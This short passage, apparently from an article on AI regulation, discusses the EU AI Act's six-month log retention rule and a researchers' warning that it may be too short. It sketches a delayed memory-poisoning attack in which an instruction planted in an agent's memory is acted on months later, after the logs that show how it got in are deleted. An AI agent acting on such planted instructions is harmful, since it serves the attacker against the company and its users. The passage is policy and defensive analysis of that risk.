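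The AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up gradually. If an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory in January and the agent acts on it in September, the company may already have deleted the log showing how the instruction got in and which model accepted it.
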